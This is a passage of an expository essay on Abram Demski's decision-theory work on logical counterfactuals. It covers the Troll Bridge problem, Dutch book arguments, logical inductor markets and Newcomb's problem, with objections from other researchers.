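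Demski thinks this solution is interesting but unprincipled. By the usual standards for beliefs, an agent that doubts a proved statement will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Someone could therefore improve its beliefs by tying them more closely to logic, and the agent would then stop crossing. Demski wants an agent that gives probability 1 to everything it sees proved and still crosses.

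### Disagreeing only inside the proof

Suppose the agent keeps separate counterfactual expectations and uses them to choose, with cdt(cross) = 10. Step 3 then fails. A proof of B would make edt(cross) −10 but leave cdt(cross) at 10, so the agent could cross simply because it expected crossing to go well, and the troll would then leave the bridge alone. The system can no longer show that B is true if B has a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

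| | edt(cross) | cdt(cross) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing that B has a proof | −10 | 10 | crosses and gets 10 |
| In fact | 10 | 10 | crosses and gets 10 |

In the first row, the system has proved something false. It can't rule this out because it can't prove that everything it proves is true. But since the argument for B no longer works, the agent may never see a proof of B, and its conditional expectation can stay at 10. The two expectations are then equal, so the Dutch book fails. They would differ only in the situation assumed in the proof.

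The troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations for crossing differ. Demski answers that such a troll punishes everyone who doesn't choose as EDT does. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross, nobody can cross safely, and not crossing is no longer a mistake.

This example shows that crossing can be rational, but the 10 was stipulated. Demski presents this solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). A reader objected that an agent with an unshakeable belief in 10 has only been given the answer, and could just as well have been given an unshakeable belief in −10. A theory of counterfactuals has to explain where the figure comes from and what could change it.

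### Three theories of counterfactual belief

Demski considers three such theories. Under the inferential theory, an agent should suppose an action the same way it would learn a fact. A Bayesian agent updates its probabilities on the action, and an agent that relies on proofs adds the action to its axioms. Demski sees this as the basic idea behind EDT. It leads almost inevitably to the wrong answer in Troll Bridge, because an agent that has proved "if I cross, I get −10" and then adds "I cross" must conclude "I get −10". He thinks the theory is probably wrong for this reason.

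The subjective theory comes from Eisenstat and takes probability theory as its model. The laws of probability don't tell anyone how likely rain is, only which sets of beliefs fit together. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals could allow many different beliefs about untaken actions and exclude only incoherent ones. In the permissive version, the agent has basic statements of the form C(A|B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true", which obey one axiom:

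If C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

Suppose an agent believes "if I were to take the 5, I would get 1,000". If it takes the 5 and gets 5, the axiom implies that the belief was false. If it never takes the 5, the axiom does not constrain the belief. The permissive theory may include further axioms, as long as they are weak enough to let a rational agent two-box in Newcomb's problem. It has no chicken rule and no forced exploration, so the agent tries an action that looks worse only when the information seems worth the expected loss.

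A permissive agent can cross the troll's bridge, because a proof of B doesn't determine its counterfactual expectations. But its two kinds of belief can also differ, and the Dutch book exploits that difference. Eisenstat favoured this approach for some time, until the Dutch book argument changed his mind.

Demski's own proposal, the restrictive theory, would add constraints that make counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. The constraints must not force the two expectations to be equal at every moment, and a proof that crossing is bad must not be enough to lower cdt(cross). Demski had not constructed such a theory when he proposed it. He described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics, but that mathematics includes the constraints.

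Jessica Taylor takes a different view in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. If a deterministic program outputs 10, a world where it outputs 5 is logically incoherent. Taylor argues that nobody has given a good account of what would happen in such worlds, and that in a sense nobody can, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction. One of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

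Demski agrees that agents don't need to find the one correct counterfactual, and thinks her view resembles the subjective theory. But he thinks her view also includes the inferential theory, and is surprised that she treats the two theories as so close. The difference between them matters in Troll Bridge. Someone who denies that there are counterfactual facts can still let an agent keep a belief that crossing is worth 10. But if the agent has to evaluate crossing by adding the assumption that it crosses to what it knows, the proof of B still makes it stay.

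### A correct hypothesis that earns nothing

To see what the permissive theory lets an agent learn, Demski imagines Newcomb's problem over many rounds, with a perfect predictor, 1 in the small box and 10 or nothing in the large one. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to one-boxing. Under the physical hypothesis, the contents don't depend on the choice, so

cdt(one-box) = 10p and cdt(two-box) = 1 + 10p

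Under the logical hypothesis, the contents always match the choice, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1.

| p | Physical hypothesis: one-box, two-box | Logical hypothesis: one-box, two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1, 1.1 | 10, 1 |
| 0.5 | 5, 6 | 10, 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9, 10.9 | 10, 1 |

When the agent is nearly sure what it will do, the hypotheses make almost the same prediction about that action and differ only about the other one, so the agent learns very little from the result. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis would one-box only to gain information, because it always expects 1 less from one-boxing than from two-boxing in the current round.

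The result seems more informative at p = 0.5. The physical hypothesis predicts a payoff of 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, but the agent will get 10 if it one-boxes or 1 if it two-boxes, as the logical hypothesis predicts. Suppose the agent's beliefs are prices in a logical inductor's market, where traders who accept the physical hypothesis have most of the money. A trader who accepts the logical hypothesis pays 5 for a share in the payoff of one-boxing and sells a share in the payoff of two-boxing for 6.

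If the agent one-boxes and gets 10, the axiom requires the first share to be worth 10, so the trader gains 5. But the axiom doesn't apply to two-boxing, which didn't happen. The physical traders infer that the large box was full and that two-boxing would have brought 11. The price of the second share rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses 5.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
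| One-boxing share, bought at 5 | price rises to 10: +5 | price falls to 0: −5 |
| Two-boxing share, sold at 6 | price rises to 11: −5 | price falls to 1: +5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The gains and losses cancel for every other value of p too. If the agent one-boxes, each price rises by 10(1 − p), and if it two-boxes, each falls by 10p. If p is accurate, the trader can't do better by buying only the first share, because it gains 10(1 − p) with probability p and loses 10p with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of zero. The trader predicts the payoff correctly in every round but never gains enough money to change the prices. The agent can therefore keep believing that the other choice would have paid 1 more.

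Demski reached a similar conclusion without a proof and left open whether a cleverer trader could profit. A reader doubted that the physical hypothesis would survive. If its supporters had to sell their shares in the untaken option, the only buyers might be traders who think those shares are worth 1. In this reader's market, the price of these shares stays constant, and the logical traders profit from the action the agent takes. Demski replied that the wealthier physical traders would move the price when they learned what the agent had done, but he welcomed the possibility that he was wrong. The answer seems to depend on how the traders bid as well as on what they believe.

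Eisenstat once suggested that the agent's stubbornness might be reasonable. The agent one-boxes only to gain information, so perhaps the predictor fills the large box only for agents with that motive. The agent would then get 10 when it experimented but nothing when it one-boxed because it thought that was best. No experiment can refute this suspicion. Demski accepts that learning is impossible if the suspicion is true, but he doesn't think this justifies a rule that always favours the physical hypothesis. He thinks an agent should be able to learn what the 5 and the 10 are worth by trying them.

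### Refunding the bets

The logical trader fails to profit because its bet on the untaken option stays open, and traders who disagree with it set the price. Suppose the market instead refunds every bet on an option that the agent doesn't take. Whichever option the agent takes, the logical trader then gains 5 on that share, at the expense of the physical traders, and gets a refund on the other. As its wealth grows, the prices move towards 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, which gives the agent a reason to one-box. The restrictive theory is meant to produce this kind of convergence.

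Ordinary conditional bets also give refunds, but they bring back the troll problem. A trader usually builds a bet on A given B by combining a bet on "A and B" with a bet against B that returns the stake if B is false. Once the agent has proved that it gets −10 if it crosses, a bet on "I cross and get 10" is worthless. The conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, and the proof works as before.

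Demski therefore suggests a single contract that traders can't split into parts. It pays according to the result if the agent crosses, and returns the stake if the agent stays. A trader who sells it cheaply because of the proof profits only if the agent crosses and gets −10. If every crossing so far has brought 10, the price can stay near 10 despite the proof. Demski grants that this sounds like "a huge hack".

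It also departs further from standard probability theory than philosophers' proposals usually do. Even Hajek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint wherever the ratio is defined. In Demski's market, the price of a conditional contract could differ from the ratio even in those cases. Demski would accept this so that the agent can reason about Troll Bridge correctly, and he hopes that experience would keep the price and the ratio in agreement in practice.

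The refunds also bring back the problem of the untaken action. If the agent is certain to one-box, the market will refund every contract on two-boxing, so a rich trader can set any price for those contracts, as in Garrabrant's example. The contracts give the agent useful expectations only if every action has some chance of happening. Demski concludes that the agent would most likely still need the chicken rule, though he hopes he is wrong. An agent that must give every action some chance faces the Scary Door problem again.

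Demski doesn't think the chicken rule would make the agent fail Troll Bridge again. Inside the proof, an agent that crosses might have followed the rule, but it might also have crossed because the contract for crossing had a high price. A high price is a good reason to cross, so the system can't infer that the troll destroys the bridge.

Outside advice could also correct a belief about an untaken action. Eisenstat's theorem about agents that trust their own choices requires feedback on counterfactuals, which an agent acting alone never gets. Demski suggests that a person could provide some of this feedback by correcting only the expectations that look very wrong. The agent would not have to take the action, but the person would have to know what it would lead to.

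### Would the troll come back?

A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suspected that separating the two kinds of belief only postpones the problem. Suppose the agent draws its counterfactual conclusions in a separate system, X, which follows roughly the same rules as ordinary logic, and a new troll destroys the bridge if X is inconsistent. The agent can then repeat the earlier proof inside X and again refuse to cross. To avoid this, X must lack some rule of ordinary logic. But if we knew which rule to remove, the reader argued, we could remove it from the agent's ordinary reasoning and would not need two systems.

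Demski answers that X should be very weak, with so few constraints that counterfactual beliefs may even violate logic. But he considers the objection serious. An agent that starts without any logic may come to believe something like ordinary arithmetic from experience, and then the troll can stop it again. His proposal also allows a rational agent to cross without requiring it to, so an agent whose traders start with the wrong distribution of money might still not cross. He had no proposal for a system that would rule out the troll's argument as irrational.

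Another reader worried that an agent might keep using an expectation after proving it wrong. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice" he was making. In his view, such an expectation conflicts with logic but not with experience. If the agent has crossed many similar bridges and got 10 each time, he would rather it trusted that record. The agent he describes would also never see the proof, because the proof exists only if the agent would let it determine the choice.

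The same reader suggested that an EDT agent could avoid the problem by deciding to stop thinking before it found the proof, or by returning to an earlier state of belief afterwards. Demski replied that the proof is short, so an agent that stopped in time would often stop before it had thought enough to form reasonable beliefs. Returning to an earlier state can remove information the agent needs. For example, if a predictor punishes anyone who discovers its rules and then fails to take a certain action, an agent that erases its discovery of the rules no longer knows how to avoid the punishment.

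Some critics reject the demand that the two expectations agree. According to Demski, Garrabrant would say that probability suits only things an agent can't affect, and that the consequences of the agent's actions need a different concept. If so, the Dutch book argument fails, because it treats an agent's own action as something to bet on. Demski replies that ordinary probabilities, suitably generalised, seem able to do everything required, so there is little reason to give them up. This doesn't directly refute the objection, and it would be a stronger reply if he had a working restrictive theory.

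Vanessa Kosoy asked why an agent should care that imaginary traders could exploit it if its environment never offers those trades. Demski accepted this as a weakness of arguments from traders, but he values them because they lead to principles that are attractive for other reasons. Kosoy also asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent would fail in a specific case because it doesn't respect logic in Demski's sense. Demski knew of no such case, and thought the agent might handle Troll Bridge well by discarding hypotheses that lead to bad results. It would then cross the bridge, but this wouldn't show what is wrong with the proof. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

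A later commenter on Demski's proposal outlined a theory of logical counterfactuals meant to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book. The theory was not yet fully formal and had no account of learning, so it did not provide the convergence that the restrictive theory requires.

Demski also wanted to know whether agents that follow the restrictive theory would keep it if they could rewrite themselves. He expected permissive agents to do badly by this test, because they would want to change themselves before facing Newcomb's problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the general question of when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.
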